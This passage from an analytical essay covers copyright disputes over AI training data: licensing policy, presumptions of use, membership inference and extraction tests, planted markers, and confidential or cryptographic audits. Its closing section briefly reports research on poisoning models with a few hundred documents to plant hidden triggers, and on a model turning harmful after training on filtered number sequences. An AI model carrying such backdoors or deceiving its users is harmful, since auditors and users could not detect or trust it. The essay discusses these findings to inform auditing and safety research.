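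This is evidence that copyright can affect an investment, but only weak evidence of how much. A company negotiating with a government gains by saying that its investment depends on the outcome, even if it would have invested anyway. The independent senator David Pocock alleged that ministers were considering a carve-out in return for at least A$50 billion of data centres and about A$350 million a year for a creative fund. The government rejected that description.

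In July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that no company would train on Australian work "without the artist's control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). By October, leaked slides showed officials testing opt-outs, according to IBTimes UK (*Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped*, 2026). The government is still considering compulsory, collective and voluntary licensing, and Hamilton Locke expects draft legislation in early 2027 (*No free pass for AI*). A former chair of the competition regulator has warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer (*Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms*, 2026).

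### What would stricter rules cost?

Biga's Meta-funded policy brief, which the Brussels think tank the Lisbon Council published in September 2026, makes the case that strict rules drive companies away. Biga compares the United States, Japan, Singapore, Germany, Italy and Poland, and estimates how much EU economic output would gain by 2035 under different rules for mining:

| Rule | Estimated gain in EU output by 2035, compared with an opt-in |
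|---|---|
| No restrictions on mining | €1.2 trillion |
| Opt-out, as now | €942 billion |
| Opt-in | None (the baseline) |

On these figures the present rule keeps 79% of the possible gain, and the right to opt out costs €258 billion. Biga's explanation is that an opt-in rule would give every owner a veto, so a developer might never assemble a useful corpus. He also argues that changing the current rule would create new uncertainty for companies that built their operations around it.

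Biga's €942 billion estimate depends heavily on the assumption that an opt-in would substantially slow AI development, so it is best read as the cost of a severe slowdown, if an opt-in caused one. Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* (2026) also uses a figure of €1.2 trillion, but for the annual gains from adopting generative AI in the EU. European businesses can adopt models trained in Texas, as British businesses already do, so a country can lose model training without losing most of the benefit of using AI. The loss would be much larger if developers also stopped selling there.

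Rightsholders predict the opposite effect. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents American film, music and publishing groups among others, told Albanese that compulsory licences or licensing quotas would pay creators a tiny fraction of their work's value. It expects voluntary deals to stop, which would reduce the supply of new work and eventually AI investment. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups objected that a developer could gain the right to use everyone else's work by paying into a fund or signing a set number of deals. They also said that Europe's opt-out does not work in practice.

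These letters give no estimate to compare with Biga's, and their writers sell the licences they want to protect. Their argument about existing markets is strongest for owners with large archives. The Copyright Agency (2026), which licenses text and images in Australia, knows of no market failure there, but the UK assessment finds that most reported deals are between large owners and large developers.

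The Copyright Agency also wants compensation for Australians whose work developers used to train models in other countries. Getty's case shows that this would be hard to get under ordinary copyright law, because an Australian court would have to find infringement in copying that happened abroad. A charge on selling the model in Australia would avoid that problem, but a developer could choose not to sell there rather than pay it.

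## Can outsiders check what a model was trained on?

An owner who wants payment under any of these laws must first show that a developer used her work, and the evidence is usually on the developer's computers. Matulionyte points out in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* that owners who would rather sell a licence than sue have the same difficulty.

### The problem of proof

In August 2025 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed a group of authors' claim that the software company Databricks trained its model DBRX on pirated books. The authors had added the claim to their existing suit over MPT, an older model made by Databricks' subsidiary MosaicML. They made it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they suspect something but cannot yet show it. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Breyer grants Mosaic ML's partial motion to dismiss copyright claims* (2025) quotes the judge's reason,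 that the authors gave no facts about what Databricks had actually used. Legaltech Monitor's *Discovery is not a fishing expedition* (2025) describes the ruling as a sign of the dilemma copyright owners face when developers keep training details confidential.

Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Beats Authors' Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (2025) reports that the MPT claim continued, so the case stayed in discovery. The authors used what they learned there to rewrite the DBRX claim, and in April 2026 Breyer let it proceed. Databricks objected that the authors alleged copying only during DBRX's early development, not in its final training dataset. Breyer replied in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026) that he needed evidence to decide how closely the copying was tied to the finished model. The public copy of the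 order has blanks where it describes what Databricks did, so other authors cannot use it to find out whether their books were involved.

An author whose only complaint was about DBRX would have needed facts about its training corpus to get into court, but could have gotten those facts only through discovery once she was there. The writers who sued over Books3 avoided this problem because the developers had named the dataset themselves.

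### Should courts presume that a developer used a work?

France may shift some of the burden of proof to developers. Six senators introduced a bill to do so in December 2025 (Darcos, Evren and colleagues, *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation des contenus culturels*, 2025). Under the version that the Senate passed in April 2026 (Sénat, *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels*, 2026), a civil court would presume that a developer had used a protected work if a clue from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The developer could then try to prove otherwise. The rule would also apply to lawsuits already under way.

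*Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026), a deputy's report to the National Assembly on the bill, gives examples of clues, such as a model's memorisation of protected text or proof that a developer used pirate libraries. Both are good evidence. Maurel also suggests that output "in the style of" an artist could be enough. That is much weaker evidence, because a model can learn a film studio's style from fan art and posters without a copy of any particular film.

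The presumption covers only whether a developer used a work, not whether that use infringed copyright. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French state on draft laws, stressed this in March 2026. It also found the bill compatible with EU law, since member states set their own rules of evidence. A developer presumed to have used the regional news site's articles could still rely on the mining exception if the owner had not opted out.

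AI companies say nobody can prove that a work was not among billions of scraped items. The Journal du Net opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) agrees and predicts more lawsuits and harm to French AI. Industry groups have warned that some models could become unavailable in France, though Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026) notes that they did not name any. Maurel replies that a company is responsible for being able to trace what it puts into its product.

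The objection about proving a negative is partly right. A developer that has kept its corpus can search it for a novel, but it will find it harder to convince a judge that the corpus is complete, and harder still to rule out a paraphrase of the novel written by another model. Even so, a company with good records would be far better able to rebut the presumption than one that had deleted them. The presumption would therefore weaken the incentive that American lawsuits give developers to keep fewer records.

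It would also change the calculation in the earlier model. Suppose it raises a silent developer's chance of losing on the question of use from 20% to 60%, while an open developer's chance stays at 70%. The silent developer's expected liability then rises from $90 million to $270 million, and disclosure adds only $45 million to that. A 3% chance of the maximum AI Act fine would be enough to make disclosure cheaper, compared with 15% before.

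The French bill has stalled. The Assembly's culture committee voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November 2026 (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). Deputies were due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée nationale* (2026). In the United States, Senator Peter Welch's proposed TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena training records, and courts would presume copying if a developer did not comply.

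### Does the model treat the text as familiar?

Owners who cannot get the records can question the model. The commonest technical test is membership inference, which looks for signs that a model has met a text before. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To test a passage x of T tokens, the examiner feeds it in and records the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. The average surprise, called the loss, is:

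L(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Training lowers a model's loss, or prediction error, on the training text, so a low loss on a passage suggests that the model has seen it. But any model can easily predict a cliché or a standard legal notice. Stronger tests therefore compare the suspect model with many reference models, some trained with the passage and some without it, to see which group it resembles.

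*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives the best measurement of how well membership inference works, meaning how well a test can tell whether a passage was in a model's training data. The researchers trained over 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and about a billion parameters, on parts of C4. They scored the test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. Under ordinary training conditions the score never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. When they trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Frontier models are much larger than any of these, and no writer could afford to train even one reference model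 of that size.

Some tests that need less computing seemed to do better in earlier studies, with scores of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues explain that those studies compared text from before a model's training cutoff with newer text. A model from 2023 will predict an article about the events of 2025 poorly whatever it was trained on, so the tests may have detected when the text was written instead of whether it was in the training data. Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, add that existing methods often misclassify unseen text as training text.

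A court would care most about such false accusations. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers now judge a test by how many training passages it catches while wrongly flagging only a small share of unseen passages, such as one in a thousand. Suppose a test catches 1% of training passages at that setting, and a judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer used a passage. A positive result should raise the judge's estimate to about 91%. A negative result should lower it only to 49.8%, because the test misses 99% of training passages.

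Even the 91% figure depends on knowing the false alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can measure this rate for a commercial model, because that would take a copy of the same model trained without the text. Developers can also weaken the tests by rewording their data before training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) found that nine membership inference tests lost much of their power when the model had learned from paraphrases, and concluded that the tests cannot stand alone as evidence.

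### Can outsiders get the text back out?

Extraction gives much stronger evidence when it works. An examiner gives the model the opening of a book and repeatedly asks it to continue. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested this on four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 simply complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of one book almost word for word, and nearly all of two books still in copyright. The false alarm rate for a result like this is close to zero, because a model wouldn't reproduce a novel that closely by coincidence.

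Most of the tests on the eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less, but the developers may still have trained on those books. In *Kadrey*, Meta had used the plaintiffs' books, yet the plaintiffs' expert could not get more than about 50 words of any of them out of Llama. A model may have learned from a book without storing it, or a filter may block the output. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the passages that extraction recovers and those that membership inference detects, so one test missing a passage is weak evidence that the other will miss it too.

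Extraction also can't show which copy of a book the developer used. The same novel could have come from a shadow library or a scanned second-hand paperback, and under Alsup's ruling that difference decides whether the copying was lawful.

### Planting a marker

An owner can prepare for a dispute by hiding something distinctive in her text before she publishes it. The lyrics site Genius alternated straight and curly apostrophes in its transcriptions, and in 2019 it accused Google of copying them after the same pattern appeared in Google's search results. Genius's lawsuit failed because it did not own the copyright in the lyrics and the courts held that copyright law overrode its contract claims.

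A marker in training text has to remain detectable after a language model is trained on it. The owner of the regional news site might invent 1,000 equally odd phrases, pick one at random, leave a sealed record of her choice with a notary, and put that phrase in her articles. Later she measures how probable each of the 1,000 phrases is under the model. If hers ranks highest, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 1,000. The 999 unused phrases serve as the comparison, so she doesn't need a second model.

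*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tested markers designed to change how a model responds to particular questions. The AUC stayed above 0.86 after full paraphrasing, because some of the markers steer the model's choice of topic and not only its wording. That is far better than ordinary membership inference, but markers can't help detect training on the 175,000 articles the owner published before she thought of using them. A developer could also filter markers out, and if a model missed or forgot the phrase, the lack of a response would again not prove that the articles were left out of its training data.

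### Looking at the records in confidence

Ertan and colleagues note that the *Bartz* ruling relied entirely on documents and Anthropic's own admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. Access to the records is therefore more useful than any of these tests, and there are ways to give outsiders access without revealing them to competitors.

| Route | Who sees the records | What it can verify | Where it has been used |
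|---|---|---|---|
| Court inspection | The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts | Whether particular works are in the files the developer produces | Suits by authors and *The New York Times* against OpenAI |
| Regulator's demand | Officials | Whether internal documents match the public account | The EU's requests; Italy's inquiry into DeepSeek |
| Outside certification | The certifier | Whether the developer had permission for the data it declares | Fairly Trained's certificates |
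| Cryptographic proof | In the strictest form, nobody | Whether the declared data produced the model | Research models |

In a lawsuit, a protective order sets the terms of inspection and forbids the inspectors to disclose what they see. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of authors who were suing it examine training data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. For *The New York Times* it set up two virtual machines. After the newspaper's side had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI engineers erased the results saved on one machine. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, and the *Times*'s lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. An inspection covers only data that still exists, so nobody could search the two LibGen collections that OpenAI had deleted in 2022.

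Regulators can ask what a model was trained on without filing a lawsuit. The AI Act requires most providers to document where their training data came from and how they selected it, and to give that documentation to the AI Office on request. The Office's August requests show that it is willing to ask. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it used that data for training. The regulator judged the reply inadequate and within days ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. No author could have stopped a service that fast. But officials mostly read what a company gives them, so they may never learn of a dataset that the documents leave out.

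Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex founded in 2024, certifies models whose developers had consent for their data or used open or public-domain material. Its first nine certificates went mostly to music companies. Models trained on KL3M, the collection of government documents, later earned one too. Certification gives customers useful information about the developers who apply, but a company that trained on pirated books has no reason to apply. Matulionyte thinks certification also faces problems of cost, feasibility and effectiveness.

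### Can mathematics replace trust?

A developer could commit itself to a corpus without publishing it. The developer would run every file through a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, then combine the fingerprints into one and publish that. If the developer later added or removed a file, the corpus would no longer match the published fingerprint.

This shows that the corpus hasn't changed since, but not that the model learned from it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed that the developer also save copies of the model at intervals during training. A checker picks some intervals at random, reruns the training on the declared data and compares the weights. If the developer cheated in 1% of the intervals, a checker who reran 100 intervals would have a 63% chance of picking at least one where the developer cheated,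 and a 95% chance with 300.

The checker in this scheme has to see the data. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that by letting one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built such a proof system for training neural networks, and needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step on a network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

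If the cost fell far enough, these proofs could show that a list of training data is complete, which no test of a finished model can do. They would still miss anything outside the final training run. According to the authors, Databricks copied books while developing DBRX, and a perfect proof about DBRX's final training dataset would not have revealed it. The proofs also cannot show that the developer had a licence.

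### What secrecy costs safety research

Outsiders also need to know what is in a corpus to judge whether a model is reliable. In 2023 the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. It solved all ten problems published before its training cutoff and none of ten recent ones. It had most likely seen the old problems or their solutions in training, but only OpenAI could check. The old problems would have badly misled anyone who used them to predict how well the model would program or how dangerous its hacking might be.

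Researchers can inspect an open corpus. Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined C4 and found that its filter for offensive words had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. A developer that applied a similar filter to a private corpus could introduce the same bias, and outsiders could not trace it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to over 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset, then published a cleaned version. A private image collection scraped from the web may well contain similar material, but outsiders would have no list of links to check.

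Poisoned data is harder to find, even with access to the training corpus. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and that this number hardly changed with the size of the corpus. An auditor who read a random sample of a trillion-token corpus would almost certainly miss the malicious documents.

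Harmful data may not look harmful either. The researchers who ran the owl experiment also trained a model to misbehave and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions. Web text is unlikely to have this effect, because it requires the model that produces the data and the model trained on it to be closely matched. But a developer that trains on its own models' output could meet that condition, and an auditor could read every document in a harmful corpus of this kind and still approve it.

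Access to the training data is still useful because it lets outside researchers run experiments as well as read the documents. A researcher who finds that a model deceives its users can remove the suspect documents, retrain a small version and see whether the behaviour disappears. Without the data, she can only describe the behaviour. Some developers do this work themselves, but then outsiders can't check the results.

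### Could audits be separated from lawsuits?

Safety researchers can look for hidden triggers without knowing whose novels a model learned from, and authors mostly don't care about such triggers. This suggests that developers could let auditors inspect training data without increasing their copyright risk. But plaintiffs can demand an auditor's report in discovery and may use it as evidence.

In the French Assembly, *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) proposed a modest safe harbour that would have exempted providers from the presumption of use if they met the AI Act's transparency duties. Owners could still have sued these providers, but would have had to prove use in the ordinary way. The amendment failed. Its weakness was that a provider can complete the EU template without telling most authors anything. Maurel's report quotes groups representing writers, journalists and film producers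 that rejected any claim that the template is transparent enough. In March 2026, the European Parliament asked for a similar but stricter rule, under which the presumption would apply unless developers were fully transparent.

A confidential register would go further. Developers would deposit fingerprints of their training data with a public body, and a copyright owner could submit her book to be checked for a match. If the body confirmed a match, she could sue, so developers would have the same reason as now to omit works from what they disclose. If the body withheld the result, or a court could not use it, the register would help regulators and researchers but not her.

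Rightsholders object that such schemes would shield infringement. If Anthropic could have gained immunity by showing an auditor its pirated library, the owners of 482,460 works would have lost about $3,100 per work, and the company would have kept the benefit of copying first and disclosing later. This objection is strong against immunity for the copying itself but weaker against protection for the audit alone. Congress gave American hospitals this narrower protection in 2005, when it barred most uses in lawsuits of the reports they prepare for patient safety organisations. A patient's lawyers can still obtain her medical records. A similar rule for AI would keep an auditor's findings out of court but leave the corpus, the download logs and the staff messages open to discovery.

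Owners might accept more protection for developers if developers paid for it. With the figures used earlier, a developer that discloses nothing expects to pay $90 million for 500,000 works, or $180 each, so it would have little reason to join a scheme that charged much more. If a presumption of use raised its expected liability to $270 million, it might pay up to $540 a work to settle that liability and open its records. Developers would therefore have more reason to accept a paid safe harbour in a country that had already adopted a presumption like the one in the French bill.
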